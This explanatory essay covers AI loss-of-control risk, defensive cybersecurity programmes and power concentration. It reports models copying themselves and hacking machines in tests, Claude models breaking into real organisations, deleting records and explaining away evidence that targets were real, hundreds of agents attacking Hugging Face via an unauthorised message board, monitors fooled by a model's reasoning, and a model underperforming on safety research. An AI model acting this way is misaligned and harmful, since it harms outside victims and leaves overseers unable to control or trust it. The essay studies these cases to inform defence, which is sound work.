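Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that fits on one data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of runs, excluding those in which it refused. In another test it moved from Canada to the United States, Finland and India, breaking into three machines in turn. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. Stronger models have come out since and would probably succeed more often.

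The targets were easy, though. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and kept its login details where a real website rarely would. Air and colleagues also told the agent where to look, but they think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and have enough graphics chips. And they told the agent to make copies, so the test measured whether it could do so, not whether it would choose to. They note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025, even though models' measured ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

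*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares two studies from 2025 that point in opposite directions, and finds that neither showed a model sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles. The Palisade experiment went further than either study by combining the break-in with the copying, but it did not test whether a model could earn enough to cover its costs or survive a defender who fought back.

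METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to answering that last question. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it highly robust against security measures. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR does not present the study as strong accountability, because the companies could have dropped out without anyone announcing it. The finding still suggests that in early 2026 defenders had a good chance of removing a rogue deployment once they noticed it.

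### Why response time matters

Each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one copy would become nearly 17 million within a day, and the AI would soon run out of suitable machines. How fast it spread would therefore depend less on copying time than on how quickly it could find new machines, which nobody has measured.

Suppose, for illustration, that the number of copies of an autonomous AI doubles every week. One copy becomes 16 after four weeks and 256 after eight, so a government that needs eight weeks to respond faces 16 times as many copies as one that needs four. Ordinary office delays, such as taking a month to clear an outside expert, would then be very damaging.

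But defenders do not have to catch every copy at once. The next table starts with 100 copies and assumes that defenders begin removing them immediately.

| Share of copies removed each week | Copies after 4 weeks | Copies after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 25,600 |
| 25% | 506 | 2,563 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 41 | 17 |

Removing half of the copies each week stops the growth, and removing slightly more shrinks the population. But if defenders start in week 8, removing half each week only holds the number at 25,600, and they have 256 times as much work to do as if they had started at once. The table also optimistically assumes that the surviving copies are no harder to find than those already removed.

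Several things could slow the growth. Few servers on the open internet have suitable chips, and the AI would take over the easiest ones first. Owners may notice slow machines or high bills, and patches would block some ways in. Renting is also expensive. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give for a single A100 chip, running 1,600 copies would cost about $270,000 to $540,000 a week. But *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that an AI becomes more capable as it gains computing power, so growth could make further growth easier.

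### What the 2026 incidents tell defenders

AI models broke into real organisations in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases, all during security tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Each test required a Claude model to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional organisation's machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, which is normal in such tests.

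- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because it shared a name with the fictional one. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
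- **An internal research model** broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it worked out that they were real. Anthropic re-ran the test from that point, and the model usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 with clearer evidence, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

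The most useful lesson for defenders is how much depended on one setting. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if its partner had isolated the tests properly. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, similarly argues that the basic protections of the last three decades still decide the outcome. Sophos sells those protections, but he is probably right about these cases. Isolation is not enough on its own, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test for which AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

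Anthropic didn't find the January Opus 4.6 incident until August, although it had the full record all along. That delay is much longer than the eight weeks in the growth example. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Defenders can learn little from these incidents about how hard a rogue AI would be to remove. Each involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned task, and no copy tried to spread, hide what it had done or resist being shut down. Mythos 5 once looked for money to pay for a phone number and failed to get any, but it managed without the number. Checks on payments may therefore delay an AI without stopping it.

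In a case involving many more agents, OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. People first thought that one or two agents were responsible, but METR's investigation found that roughly 700 had attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A defender who expects one intruder when there are 700 will probably declare the problem solved too early.

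### Emergency plans for loss of control

Governments have started to plan for an AI that nobody controls, but their plans are limited. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term "loss of control" already appears in a California bill, a US Senate bill and a European code of practice, though policymakers still lack a shared definition. A Chinese standards committee issued a guide to generative AI emergencies in September 2025, and China's authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

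*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which the research organisation RAND simulated such an emergency. Current and former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, power and water has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

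The players first had to work out whether China or a rogue AI was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for war if it was China, but to get China's immediate help locking down networks if it was a rogue AI. They could not do both, so they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but did not know which ones those were or how to switch off some without switching off all of them. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario. An exercise like this cannot show which measures would work, but it shows what officials would lack on the first day.

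One of those things is an agreed trigger. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control becomes an emergency. It recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider making companies report incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and at level 2, isolated incidents occur in real use. The events of 2026 fall somewhere between these levels, since models under test harmed real victims. A scale like this is useful only if a named person must act when the level rises.

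Authority to act matters most in the first hours. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its rules after the Hugging Face attack. Staff must now pause any activity that sets off its monitoring system unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because staff must pause the activity if they are unsure. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

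Such a rule works only on the company's own machines. Axios points out that a strong AI may run on many computers at once, so turning off one would not stop it. Another proposal, from the Center for a New American Security in 2024, was for chips that stop working without a valid licence, but it would need international agreement and tamper-proof hardware. Until such chips are in use, a government would have to ask cloud companies and server owners, many of them abroad, to disconnect machines one at a time. It could agree now with the largest of them on contacts, evidence and legal powers.

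Recovery has the most in common with ordinary preparation. Gruetzemacher (2026) divides managing such an incident into response (containing and neutralising the AI) and resilience (the infrastructure and institutions that keep the damage from becoming catastrophic). A water utility would run its pumps by hand, then restore its controllers from clean copies. It would have to fix the original weakness before reconnecting them, because an AI still loose elsewhere could exploit it again. Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of life, in which case utilities would use these skills more than once.

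### When the defender is also an AI

Many of the new defences are AI models, often closely related to the ones they may have to stop, so they can share blind spots. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same attack only 1% of the time. But if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, attackers will still get past both 10% of the time.

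In a real example from Anthropic's investigation, the company tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that everything was a simulation. An earlier test, described by Axios, ran Anthropic's monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection all ten times, and only eight were caught all ten times.

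An attacker can also take over a defender's tools. If a cryptocurrency exchange uses an AI agent to look after its computers, a thief who takes control of the agent gets all the agent's access and does not have to break into each system separately. An autonomous AI could try to do the same. A defensive agent is an especially attractive target because it may have permission to read a company's code, change its settings and install software on every machine.

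Models may also perform below their ability on protective work without disclosing it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one model did this in its safety research.

The usual reply is that defenders should not rely on one kind of protection, and Anthropic's results partly support this. The safeguards that block hacking requests in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents that the company studied in depth, including the one that fooled the other monitor. But Anthropic tested the safeguards on attacks it already knew about, and it built both the safeguards and the monitor. Monitors from different developers, trained on different data, would probably share fewer mistakes.

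Simple protections that contain no AI share even fewer weaknesses. No argument can change what a float switch does when the tank is full, and a one-way gateway cannot carry a command into the plant, whoever sends it. A company can also require two people to approve any large payment or any change to every machine at once, so that whoever hijacks its AI tool cannot do the most damaging things alone, though this makes the tool slower and less useful. Running two AI monitors is unrealistic for a small utility, but a service that watches hundreds of utilities could use several.

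### How much stronger is the AI?

These measures make most sense against an AI that is somewhat better at hacking than the best human hackers. It would still need chips and money, and it would still make mistakes that someone might notice. Defenders would have comparable models, far more computing power and physical possession of nearly all the machines. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that loss of control would require an AI to combine several abilities over a long time in the real world, which systems at the time could not do. The incidents that came to light that summer make this less reassuring, because single models broke into real systems during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, though they still fell well short of a lasting escape.

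An AI far beyond human ability might find flaws in every patched system, persuade employees to let it in, or foresee emergency plans written for a weaker opponent. Defenders could no longer count on having a model nearly as good. Most supporters think preparing for such an AI is difficult but worth trying, as the title of the essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests. The essay also discusses a more hopeful RAND paper, which argues that people can design practical safeguards for American infrastructure against a future superintelligence. The essay notes that these safeguards would be valuable because they would also work against a superintelligence that obeyed a criminal or a single ambitious company. Nobody can test the idea yet because no such system exists.

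A utility also won't know in advance which kind of AI it will face. It makes sense to prepare for the weaker kind, since that work also helps against human attackers, and to leave the stronger kind to the people who might build it. If a company trains a system that no defender could contain, its decisions about whether to train it, how to test it and when to stop will matter much more than anything a water utility has done.

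## Do defensive programmes speed up dangerous AI?

Companies decide whether to train a more dangerous AI system partly by whether customers will pay for it, and defenders are among those customers. Vaintrob wants governments to adopt AI sooner, but she expects this to increase investment in AI, and it could leave society less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. Other countries might also see this adoption as a threat and rush to automate.

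Defence could bring dangerous AI closer in four ways:

- Developers earn money from defenders, and the publicity attracts investors.
- Training that makes a model better at repairing flaws also makes it better at attacking.
- Rivals see a government adopting AI and speed up their own work.
- A developer uses the needs of defenders to justify building its next model.

### A test in months

A programme helps a participant if it shortens that participant's adoption lag by more than it brings the threat forward. Suppose a programme cuts a hospital's lag from 12 months to 8, but also makes the threat arrive one month earlier. That hospital gains three months. A hospital outside the programme still needs 12 months, so it loses one month.

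The next table assumes that both hospitals start now and that the threat would otherwise have arrived in month 6.

| | Adoption lag | Threat arrives | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hospital, without the programme | 12 months | Month 6 | 6 |
| Participant | 8 months | Month 5 | 3 |
| Hospital outside the programme | 12 months | Month 5 | 7 |

If every hospital counts equally, total exposure falls only if more than a quarter of them take part. Project Glasswing had about 200 partners, a tiny fraction of the organisations that AI-assisted attackers might target. But its partners repair software that other people use, so outsiders who install the patches also benefit. A programme that trains the staff of 200 hospitals does much less for everyone else, so it is harder to justify if it makes the threat arrive sooner.

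The test should count only the acceleration that the programme causes. If a company would have trained a model anyway, giving it to defenders first does not make it arrive sooner. The test also treats all months alike, which is a serious weakness. Losing a month to learn how to control a much stronger AI could be far worse than losing a month to prepare for criminals, and it is not clear that patching any number of hospitals' systems would make up for it.

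### Does defensive spending matter to developers?

One critic of Vaintrob's essay objected that government contracts would increase AI companies' revenue and so shorten the time until dangerous AI arrives. She replied that the effect was probably small because private customers and investors supply most of the money. The sums from 2026 mostly support her:

| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Glasswing's credits and donations | Up to $104 million |
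| Proposed yearly budget for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | $100 million |
| Computing request for American spy agencies | $9 billion |
| Anthropic's sale of shares in November | More than $81 billion |
| Anthropic's deals for computing power | $500 billion |

The CAISI figure comes from a draft bill described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and the share sale figure comes from *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The $500 billion comes from a critic's list of Anthropic's actions, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of spending over different periods, but Glasswing's budget equals about 0.13% of what Anthropic raised from investors in one sale. Most of that budget was free use of the model, which costs Anthropic money at first.

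The spy agencies' $9 billion is harder to dismiss because it is about a ninth of what the share sale raised. Much of that money would pay for intelligence work rather than defence. For anyone who wants to limit acceleration, general military and intelligence spending is therefore a bigger concern than a programme that scans water utilities.

A defensive programme's publicity may speed up dangerous AI more than its revenue does. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that it could speed up other developers by showing that powerful AI makes money, which attracts investment, and by reserving computing power, which encourages suppliers to build more. Glasswing advertised a model so capable that Anthropic would not sell it to everyone, seven months before the company went public. Nobody can tell how much of the $81 billion came from that publicity, but 1% would be nearly eight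 times the programme's total budget.

Public orders for chips have a mixed effect. While chips are scarce, a government that buys some for defence leaves fewer for developers and may slow them slightly. Over several years, though, the extra demand encourages manufacturers to expand. The 137 chips in the example of 1,000 utilities would make no noticeable difference. A national reserve of tens of thousands might, especially if the government later lent it to companies for training.

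The same critic warned that officials who rely on AI will be reluctant to restrict it, because restrictions would hurt them too. This risk does not depend on how much a programme spends. Vaintrob shares the worry, but thinks companies would find it even easier to influence a government with no experts of its own, or with only one supplier. If she is right, governments should hire experts before signing large contracts.

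### Did anyone train Mythos to hack?

Anthropic has deliberately trained at least one model for defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in 2025. A small team improved the model's ability to find flaws, patch them and test simulated security systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. The model matched or beat the larger Claude Opus 4.1 on many security tasks, and was cheaper and faster.

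That restraint was sensible, but it could not make the training purely defensive. Attackers also have to find a flaw before they can exploit it, and a cheaper model lets them search more programs.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from training in programming, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic's technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), likewise presents it as a general-purpose model. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, but that AI models' hacking ability had already been improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

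The biggest known jump in AI hacking ability apparently did not come from a defensive training project, so cancelling such projects would probably not have prevented it. Specialised training also seems to add less than general progress, since Google's security model found only a few more flaws in Chrome's code than the ordinary version did.

If general training produces hacking ability, any developer that trains a model to write better code also makes it better at hacking, whether or not it means to. After using Claude Sonnet 4 in a simulated attack in summer 2025, Anthropic said that better models can help both attackers and defenders. Defensive programmes would then speed up dangerous AI mainly if they gave developers a reason or the money to do more general training.

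Defenders' access to a model can also help other developers catch up. Anthropic's risk report mentions distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, as well as leaks and rivals working out promising methods by studying a finished model. Restricting a model to selected defenders gives rivals fewer chances to copy or study it than a general release would, but they still learn from the announcement that its abilities are achievable.

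GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview, but this is weak evidence that Glasswing helped Zhipu AI. Chinese open-weight models were already following closed ones by several months, so a similar gap would be expected even without Glasswing.

### Would rivals react?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how other countries might respond if the United States seemed close to developing an AI that could threaten their survival. Its main concern is that a rival might attack first to prevent this, but it also mentions that frightened governments might develop and deploy AI recklessly to keep pace.

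A rival may not distinguish an American company from the American state. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power after the company's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go. A private programme such as Glasswing could therefore look like a government project, especially because the NSA has reportedly used Mythos for offensive operations.

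Rivals have less obvious reasons to worry about defensive programmes than about the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy of January 2026, described in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, or the June memorandum directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A clean copy of a pump controller's program threatens nobody, and repairing open-source software even protects rivals, because Chinese companies and hospitals run much of the same code and can install the same patches.

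There is little direct evidence of how governments have reacted. After Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out, American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing to discuss AI safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. Fear of the new models may have encouraged the talks. But governments can keep racing while they discuss safety, and one meeting does not show that either country slowed down.

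Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could promise publicly not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They warn that it might face too few consequences for breaking the promise once AI had made it overwhelmingly powerful, and that a future president might not want to keep it. As a modest substitute, a government running a defensive programme can publish its repairs and keep the agency that makes them separate from the one that hacks foreign networks. This gives rivals some evidence of what the programme does.

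### When defence becomes the reason for the next model

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks runs, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first with self-improving AI, meaning AI systems that build better ones, despite the company's own warnings that people might lose control of such systems or that a few might gain too much power from them. They also say that the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges.

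More than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they include both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. One is a co-founder of xAI, a competitor. Their motives are very different. The statement does not mention Glasswing, but its central complaint applies to any company that sells protection against a danger it is helping to create.

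The complaint has some support from inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that it and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. AI now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. These figures show that the company is using AI to build AI, though its research has not necessarily sped up by the same amount.

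Anthropic argues that someone will build these systems, and that a company at the frontier can influence how they are built. In its February risk report, it said it has to develop safety practices while competing, so that it can make them cheap enough for other developers to copy and for governments to require. It also thinks policymakers trust its warnings more because it builds some of the strongest models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this strategy a "race to the top". In an October 2026 reply to a critic, published by Mowshowitz, Amodei said the strategy worked much better from the frontier. As evidence that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, he pointed to its support for a California safety law and its strict safeguards against biological weapons.

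Anthropic also disputes that faster development is always more dangerous. In its risk report, it lists the drawbacks of speed, including less time for safety research and regulation, but suggests that speed could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. Advanced AI could also arrive while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely to produce dangerous goals, and before computing power becomes so plentiful that progress is even more sudden. These possibilities are reasonable, though they all suit a company that wants to keep developing AI. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether acceleration increases or reduces risk overall.

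Glasswing partly supports this argument, because a company a year behind could not have given defenders a four-month head start on GLM-5.3. But OpenAI opened its own programme for defenders two months before Glasswing, so defenders would probably have got early access to some strong model even without Anthropic.

The case for building the next model is weaker, because defenders have not yet made full use of the latest one. In November, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched, and business customers had repaired many others with an ordinary commercial model. A model that finds more flaws would add to the backlog. Defenders will need a stronger model when attackers get one, but that only justifies keeping up with attackers, not advancing ahead of them.

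In the same risk report, Anthropic wrote that it would have to rely more on its argument from benefits if the risks from its models rose. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It decided not to release a stronger internal model, but did not slow its development more broadly. If Anthropic wants to count defence among the benefits, it should say how many more repairs it expects from the next model and why an existing model could not make them.

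Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue more broadly, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, that AI companies and safety groups use fear of China and of human extinction to hurry AI into military systems and critical infrastructure, with lower safety standards than engineers would normally accept. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, that technical experts should measure a danger and let society decide how much of it to accept.

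The break-ins of 2026 make it harder to call the largest dangers speculative, as Khlaaf and Myers West did, but their point about standards is still right. An AI tool that can change settings on every controller in a water system needs at least as much testing as other safety equipment, even if the company selling it warns of an emergency.

### Which preparations need stronger models?

The proposals differ greatly in how much they depend on further AI progress.

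| Dependence on stronger models | Preparations |
|---|---|
| Hardly any | Hiring and training staff, listing equipment, separating networks, practising manual control, installing existing patches |
| Low | Rewriting old code, standby teams, tools built around models already on sale |
| Moderate | Continuous scanning and monitoring, reserved computing power |
| High | Early access to new models, data centres designed to run them |

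Most of Vaintrob's recommendations for strengthening agencies, such as better pay for technical staff and tidier data systems, should be high priorities because agencies would benefit from them even if AI progress stopped.

The work at the top can also save the most time. In the earlier example, doing the slow work in advance cut an institution's remaining lag from nine months to two. Such work barely brings the threat forward, so it passes the test on any reasonable estimate of the other effects.

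Of the defensive programmes, early access depends most on new models, but it does not necessarily speed up their development the most. If a company has already trained a model, giving defenders access four months before general release is better than releasing it to everyone at once. Early access becomes dangerous when the promise of it persuades a government to tolerate or pay for a model that the company would otherwise have delayed.

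### Preparing while slowing down

Slower development would also help organisations outside the programmes. In the example of the two hospitals, if a slowdown delays the threat by three months while the programme still brings it forward by one, the threat arrives in month 8. The participating hospital is ready just in time, and the other is exposed for four months instead of the six it would face with neither the slowdown nor the programme.

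Many people in the industry say they want control over the pace of AI development. By late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and senior researchers at OpenAI and Google, had signed an open letter calling for it (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #78*). Anthropic wrote on 31 August that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace "as soon as possible". In September, chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*. Buterin's proposed compute cut would be a much harsher way to slow development in an emergency.

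AI developers mostly want everyone to slow down together. In the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, because there are limits to what one developer can achieve. A company that stops alone may fall behind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to weaken its commitments further.

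Companies have voluntarily slowed parts of their work when security required it. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month to repair faults that could teach models to cheat. Defensive work can therefore take people and time away from building stronger AI, at least for a while.

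A slowdown cannot undo the release of GLM-5.3, so it would help most with abilities that no open-weight model has yet. It would also have to cover Chinese developers, or the open-weight models would keep catching up. Defenders would have to use the extra time too, since a three-month delay would do little for a utility that spent those months waiting for a budget.

Even without an international agreement, a developer could postpone the general release of each new model until maintainers had patched an agreed share of the serious flaws found by its previous model, and could pay for the people needed to patch them. Competitors might still release their models, and the delay would not help against a model that escaped during testing, but the developer would have a commercial reason to get the flaws fixed.

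## Do defensive programmes concentrate power?

A company that holds a model back until the worst flaws are patched also decides who may use it in the meantime, and so whose systems are protected first. In government programmes, officials could use tools bought for defence to spy on people or coerce them. A public body that builds its defences around one company's model can lose them overnight if the company or its government withdraws the model. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government with several suppliers depends less on any one, but if one refuses to help it spy on people, it can turn to another.

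### Who gets protected first?

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it explained that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and that many supply software that others depend on. It did not name them in the announcement or say how a rejected organisation could appeal.

Its estimate that an attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people shows that this test favours large organisations. The United States has 156,000 public water systems, including those at places such as campsites with their own supply. More than 97% of them serve fewer than 10,000 customers each, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. An attacker would have to hit at least 10,000 of these smaller systems to affect 100 million customers.

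The test is still reasonable while access is scarce. Suppose Anthropic has one place left, and can give it either to a manufacturer whose controllers run in 3,000 small utilities or to one of those utilities. Even the utility that misses out should prefer the manufacturer to get the place, because it can write patches for all 3,000. But the result is unfair if nobody then helps the utilities install them. *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to experts, small towns, schools and utilities probably could not fix everything these models find even if they had access. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Tisdale (2026) said many small water systems fall below a "cyber poverty line". She argued for equal access to help and criticised a federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity that, in her view, excludes rural water systems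 by design.

Anthropic's security requirements for partners make sense, because someone who breaks into a careless partner's systems could use the model to attack others. But the requirements also exclude the organisations with the worst security. A manufacturer or monitoring service can run the model for those organisations if someone pays for it.

Anthropic can scan volunteer maintainers' public code whether or not the maintainers have access to the model. Those with access can run a search when they have time to deal with the results, while those without it get reports when somebody else sends them. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argued that the best security tools should not go only to organisations with "the cash and the headcount". The foundation, which was a Glasswing partner, presented the project as a way to get those tools to maintainers.

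Most countries had no access. The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 of the world's nearly 200 countries. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a fear that most governments and central banks will come to depend on American companies for their security. A central bank in a poorer country benefits when Glasswing repairs Linux, because it can install the patch for free, but it gets no such help with payment software that its own staff wrote.

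Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners at the time, at most 0.2% of that number.

### Models that nobody outside can use

The companies also have models that no outside defender can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees disagreed about whether to release future frontier models, keep them for internal use or stop training them.

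Anthropic had already disclosed one such model in August, when it told Axios that "Model 2" was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. Its staff nevertheless used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for programming, agents and generating data. The company said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It was also less sure of its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

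Keeping such a model private makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but it also means that only the company benefits from it. Mills reports that some people in the industry want to make this arrangement permanent, with a few companies keeping the strongest models and selling outsiders products made with them. A company could then use a model to improve its own security, software and research years before anybody else could, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how far ahead it was.

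An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility includes its own use of models. That is right, but a company cannot independently oversee itself. METR's tests of four companies' internal models in early 2026 were a start, although the companies took part voluntarily.

### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* why exclusive access could be dangerous even in an established democracy. They start from the fact that nobody can seize or keep power alone. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to guard the streets, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep the networks running. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly.

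If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader would need far fewer people. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI cuts the number to ten people, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real people influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, and a plot that stays secret can still fail. An AI that refused illegal orders would restore some of the lost protection.

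Davidson and his co-authors then describe three ways in which AI could end up serving such a group:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey him personally, instead of following the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody with access to the training process makes a model serve him while it appears to serve everyone. If developers use that model to build the next ones, it could pass the loyalty on.
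- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government control models much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The three can reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best model could use it to build hidden loyalties into systems that the armed forces later buy. Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI systems that can replace most of the people a government relies on. Vaintrob describes a milder version that needs no plot, in which one part of government uses AI well while the others do not, so it can handle more work and gradually take over their responsibilities.

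By this argument, the danger of a defensive programme depends on what access its operators get.

| Defensive deployment | What a group seizing power could gain |
|---|---|
| Patches, memory-safe code, manual controls | Nothing, and its own hacking becomes harder |
| A central store of unpatched flaws | Ways into many systems before their owners can repair them |
| Monitoring across hundreds of networks | Knowledge of who is communicating, if the monitors can see it |
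| AI agents that can change settings on every machine | The ability to cut off payments, power or communications for chosen people |
| Military and intelligence AI | Replacements for soldiers and analysts who might refuse |

The work at the top of the table therefore protects a democracy against plotters as well as hackers. A service that monitors a utility's pump controllers needs access to the commands sent to the pumps, but not to the staff's email. If its operators ask for both, the utility should refuse.

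The government's use of AI for surveillance is already disputed. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and within hours OpenAI announced that it would supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement could still allow surveillance of American citizens. One company's refusal therefore offers little protection when the government can get models from another.

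### The suspension of June 2026

A government can also take away a defensive tool. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the 12 June order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected Glasswing partners |
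| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

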